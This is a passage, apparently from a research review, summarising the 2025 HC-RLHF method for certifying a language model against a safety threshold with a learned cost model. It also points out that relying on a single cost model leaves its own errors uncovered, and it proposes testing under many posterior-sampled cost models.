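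*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) tests the finished model instead. Its method, HC-RLHF, trains one model to score helpfulness and another, the cost model, to score harm. A language model passes only if a test on held-out data shows, with high probability, that it meets a safety threshold. This guarantee covers the language model as a whole, but because the test relies on a single learned cost model, it accounts only for the uncertainty that comes from using a limited number of prompts. If the cost model underrates some kind of harm, adding prompts will raise the statistical confidence of the result without correcting that error. To cover that error as well, a developer could run the test under many cost models drawn from a posterior and require the language model to pass under at least 95% of them.
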